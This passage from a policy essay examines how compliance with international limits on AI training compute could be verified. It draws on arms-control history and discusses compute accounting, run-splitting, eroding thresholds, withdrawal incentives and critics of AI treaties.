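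Insiders exposed the Soviet biological weapons program, and both proposals include whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues say whistleblower programs need no new technology, but their effectiveness depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. The Soviet case suggests that these programs are also slow compared with an AI training run, which is over in months. Tens of thousands of people worked for Biopreparat, but the first defector to expose it arrived 14 years after the Biological Weapons Convention took effect.

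### Declarations and auditors

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have filed declarations since 1987, but nobody is responsible for checking them. The Accord improves on this a little by requiring an outside auditor. But each company chooses its own auditor and writes its own standards, and Mascellino and Stan mention no duty to publish the findings. Financial auditors are also paid by the companies they examine, but laws govern what they must examine and report. An AI auditor under the Accord may well get deeper access than any foreign inspector got at a Soviet laboratory, but outsiders would still have to rely on the company's account of what the auditor found.

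Declarations under a treaty on compute could be much easier to check than reports about germs, because a verifier can rerun a past calculation but not a past batch of anthrax. Scher and Thiergart describe a method called compute accounting. The data center keeps a register of everything its chips did, and the verifier reruns a sample of the declared work in a facility that both sides trust. If the results match, the verifier counts that work as explained. The aim is to show that the unexplained chip time is too short for a forbidden run.

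Suppose a data center has 10,000 chips, which supply 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and a forbidden run needs 2 million. To rule out the run, inspectors have to account for more than 5.2 million chip-hours, or about 72% of the total, so they can miss more than a quarter of the activity.

### Dividing a run

Russia kept its declared troop count for Zapad-2017 just below the level that would have required it to invite observers, and it split other exercises between separate commands. A developer could similarly divide a training run between data centers. Ten centers of the same size supply 72 million chip-hours a month, so the verifier would have to account for about 97% of them to rule out the same run of 2 million chip-hours. If the run could last three months, the figure would rise to about 99%. Splitting a run between sites wastes some computing, which helps the verifier somewhat,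 but researchers are getting better at this kind of training.

Scher and Thiergart warn that sites with as few as 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large run, and that inspectors may need to monitor even fairly small data centers. Each extra site adds cost and another set of secrets to protect.

A treaty could close part of the gap by counting all the compute that goes into one model, wherever it is used. Verifiers would then have to decide which pieces of work belong to the same model, which Daley describes as a problem of accounting and attribution across companies and countries. The Vienna Document raised a similar problem with its rule on exercises under "a single operational command", which inspectors had little means of checking. Splitting AI work is almost the same tactic as splitting military exercises in Europe, and it may be harder to detect because moving data between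 sites is less visible than moving tanks.

### What an inspector could take away

Drug companies resisted inspections because they feared for their trade secrets. AI developers have a stronger version of this worry because a trained model is a large file of numbers, and a thief who copies it has the whole product.

Governments would also have secrets at stake. Daley lists what a monitor might need to see to confirm that a run stayed below a limit, including the number of chips, how they connect, how busy they are and the traffic between them. A rival could learn from this how quickly the country can mobilize computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national security work. Governments would sign the treaty, but laboratories, cloud companies and chip makers would carry out much of it, and each has its own secrets and reasons to object.

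Engineers have proposed digital versions of the covers that hid warhead designs from START inspectors. Both sides could approve software that runs in a sealed part of a chip and reports only whether a rule was kept. Both sides could also guard a separate data center for rerunning declared work. Scher and Thiergart call such a facility "a tall order" and doubt that existing chips could keep out a well-funded state.

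Keeping inspectors would be another difficulty. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, estimates that inspectors at the international nuclear and chemical agencies earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An agency that trained good AI inspectors would probably lose many of them to the companies they had inspected. Former inspectors would bring their new employers rare knowledge of how competitors work.

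### Accusations and remedies

Neither the Accord nor the published outline of the Manchester Compact includes a body to settle disputes. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which is useful but would not help if one accused another of breaking the Accord.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two countries, the parties' own officials did 95% of the inspecting. In treaties with many members, an international body supplied the inspectors about 47% of the time. They recommend a new international organization for AI that would monitor computing continuously. Unusual readings would automatically trigger a site inspection, because states rarely demand one when a great power backs the suspect.

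With an automatic trigger, no government would have to make the accusation. But the trigger would produce false alarms, and governments would argue over how sensitive to make it. It would do little in a case like the Krasnoyarsk radar, where the evidence was clear from the start. Daley wants the parties to agree in advance on what counts as a serious breach and on its consequences, such as closer inspection or loss of market access. The penalties would have to be large, since Russia kept the 9M729 missile despite American sanctions because it could tolerate them.

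Detecting violations quickly matters more for AI than it did for missiles. Russia tested the 9M729 for years before it deployed the first units, so the United States had time to notice. Daley writes that a system which catches a forbidden training run only after the model has been copied "provides information, not a warning". It is also harder to prove that a violation has been reversed. The Soviet Union could prove that it had given up its radar by demolishing it, but a developer can copy a model in moments and has no convincing way to show that it has deleted every copy.

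### A limit that wears out

The Vienna Document's thresholds became outdated as armies shrank. A limit on compute would become outdated much faster, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute.

Suppose governments limit training runs to the amount of computation that 9,000 chips do in three months, and assume that training efficiency improves threefold a year.

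| Years after the limit takes effect | A run at the limit does what once took | Chips needed to match the original run in three months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 times the limit | 9,000 |
| 1 | 3 times the limit | 3,000 |
| 2 | 9 times the limit | 1,000 |
| 3 | 27 times the limit | about 330 |

After two years, a developer who obeys the rule exactly can build a model that would originally have taken nine times the permitted compute. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, it would be 100 times. Faster chips would further reduce the figures in the last column.

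The parties could write a schedule into the treaty that cut the limit to a third of its previous value each year unless they agreed otherwise. This would avoid the problem with the Vienna Document, where any change needed everyone's consent. But after three years the limit would cover a run on a few hundred chips, and many more companies and universities would need monitoring. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for thousands of chips running for months, partly so that verification would leave smaller users alone.

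The damage depends on the rule's purpose. A fixed threshold can work for years if governments want to know when a rival starts a training run larger than any before, because the most ambitious developers will probably keep using as much compute as they can get. The same threshold fails quickly if the aim is to keep a dangerous ability out of reach. Daley adds that developers can now improve some models by giving them more computing time to answer a question, with no new training run to declare.

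Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that the Chemical Weapons Convention's inspection rules from 1997 still largely work because chemical weapons have hardly changed, while AI abilities change every 6 to 24 months. The INF Treaty's definition of a cruise missile lasted about two decades before armed drones made it awkward to apply. An AI agreement would need new definitions every year or two, and governments usually take longer than that to negotiate a change.

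### Reasons to stay out or leave

Governments left the INF and Open Skies treaties when they decided they would be better off outside them. Daley sees a similar problem at the start of any AI agreement. If a lead in AI brings a lasting and decisive advantage, the country in front has no reason to warn its rival, and only the country behind will want the deal. Both would want it if they expected the lead to be small and temporary and feared a damaging surprise.

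Each side may also suspect that the other chose the threshold to suit itself. *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* (Lewis, 2026) reports that in past talks on conventional weapons, China proposed thresholds that covered American weapons but not Chinese ones. A compute limit could similarly favor a country that has fewer advanced chips and concentrates on efficiency. American proposals can raise the same suspicion. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews a work concluding that Moscow rejected the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, because it saw the plan as a way to lock in American dominance.

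A treaty on training runs would also be easier to leave than the INF Treaty was. The superpowers had destroyed their banned missiles, so a government that wanted them back had to build new ones. A treaty on training runs would leave the chips in place, and a country could start a forbidden run on the day its withdrawal took effect. A limit on the number of chips or new data centers would give more warning, because both take time to build, but it would cost the members far more. The Accord has none of these safeguards, and a company that stopped complying would face embarrassment but, so far, no legal penalty.

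### Whether better monitoring makes a deal easier

Daley thinks better monitoring can make AI agreements harder to reach, while accepting that it could also solve the conflict between openness and secrecy. Many supporters of these agreements expect it to, with satellites, sensors and automated analysis doing more while inspectors see less. But the software that detects a forbidden run can also infer a laboratory's research schedule from harmless-looking compliance data, especially when combined with power use, hiring and published papers. A government has to consider what a rival could learn from stored data with future tools, so it offers less data, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Domestic opponents cite that doubt to call for stricter verification, which requires more access and increases the fear of spying again.

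Suppose, for illustration, that a deal is worth 2 to a government and the necessary inspections would expose secrets worth 1.6. Better analysis software then cuts the access inspectors need by a quarter but doubles what they learn from each piece of it. The exposed secrets are now worth 2.4, so the government refuses. If the software had instead halved the access and raised the leakage from each piece by only half, the exposed secrets would have been worth 1.2. Better monitoring could therefore help or hurt, and Daley gives no measurements that would show which effect is larger for AI.

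Daley suggests slowing the cycle by designing monitoring equipment that separates evidence of compliance from everything else, and by letting the host audit what it collected. Daley also suggests that experts whom both sides trust test the system's weaknesses before negotiators take fixed positions, so that opponents cannot keep inventing new technical objections. An international group of scientists set a precedent by spending two decades testing ways to detect nuclear explosions, and their work later went into the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley admits that AI negotiators cannot wait that long.

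With layered verification, no single method has to be very good. If six independent methods each had a 30% chance of catching a violation, together they would catch about 88% of violations. But the six layers are only "largely" independent. The devices on the cables and the power sensors would both rely on small, trusted computing centers to analyze their data. If someone compromised those centers and both methods failed, the chance of catching a violation would drop to about 76%, which is still fairly good. A state that planned its violation around all the layers at once would be a bigger problem, especially if it controlled its own chip supplier and could intimidate its own engineers.

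Each added layer of verification also exposes more information, and an interview with an engineer may reveal more than a power meter. Scher and Thiergart often propose physical access as a substitute for technology that does not exist yet, assuming strong political will. Without that will, governments have refused physical access more often than anything else. A layered system would probably be hard to cheat on a large scale, but nobody has tested one, and most of the layers available today depend on people.

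### The charge of a category error

In an article for the National Institute for Public Policy, Dodge and Hochberg reject agreements on AI altogether. They call it a "category error" to treat AI as a weapon that inspectors can count and cap, because AI is a general technology used throughout the economy. The same model can write a legal brief and help design a protein, with no change that an inspector could see. They also expect China to cheat while American courts hold American companies to the rules. They want the United States to deny China chips, chip-making tools and access to cloud computing, and to develop its own AI as fast as possible. According to a note at the end of the article, Anthropic's model Claude 4.7 wrote most of the section containing the category-error argument, using ideas from a conversation with one of the authors.

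Dodge and Hochberg are right that an inspector cannot tell what a model is for by looking at it, and the history of biotechnology supports them. But the main proposals would have inspectors count chips and chip-hours, which are physical and limited. Dodge and Hochberg say that computing time cannot be inspected or capped, without discussing compute accounting or the other methods for measuring it. The export controls they favor also depend on knowing where the chips are, so if smuggling makes an inventory hopeless, it weakens export controls too. They could fairly answer that blocking a sale is easier than inspecting a rival's data center, and that imperfect controls still slow the rival down.

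Export controls might help a future agreement. Scher and Thiergart point out that if chips are concentrated in fewer countries, verification would need the cooperation of fewer governments. But a country that had spent years under export controls might be unwilling to let inspectors in.

Soviet cheating is a better argument against treaties without inspections than against treaties in general. Moscow violated the Biological Weapons Convention on a huge scale, and it broke the ABM Treaty at Krasnoyarsk. Dodge and Hochberg also write that arms control treaties limited what the United States could learn about the weapons they covered. That claim doesn't fit START, under which American inspectors visited Russian missile bases and Washington concluded that Russia had kept to the main limits.

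Hatz anticipated objections like Dodge and Hochberg's in an earlier review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. According to Hatz, most of these works do not need AI to resemble nuclear weapons closely, because they borrow concepts for describing rivalry or study a policy to find out why it would fail for AI. The splitting of exercises is useful in this way, because a negotiator who knows how Russia used the words "single operational command" will think harder about how to define a single training run.

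Lewis, of the Center for European Policy Analysis, is also skeptical, but his objection is political and he does not call AI arms control a category error. He argues that governments would need to see the same danger, agree that they must deal with it, and keep the number of parties small. In his view the Cuban missile crisis created these conditions for nuclear weapons, and nothing comparable has happened with AI. He thinks China may be worried about AI as a weapon but believes it can manage the risk without slowing down, and that China might enter talks mainly to hold back the United States. Technical verification does not answer this objection, because it can only make an agreement possible for governments that already want one. Daley agrees that it cannot create a shared interest in restraint.

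Fujimoto and Benz suggest that it may be too early for limits on military AI, and that governments should start with confidence-building measures, such as being more open about their military AI research. The Manchester Compact, which covers AI in general, is closer to a confidence-building measure than to a treaty. The G20 has far more members than Lewis would invite, though a set of principles needs less agreement than a system of inspections. Krasodomski (2026) argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that Britain will need the support of both the United States and China.
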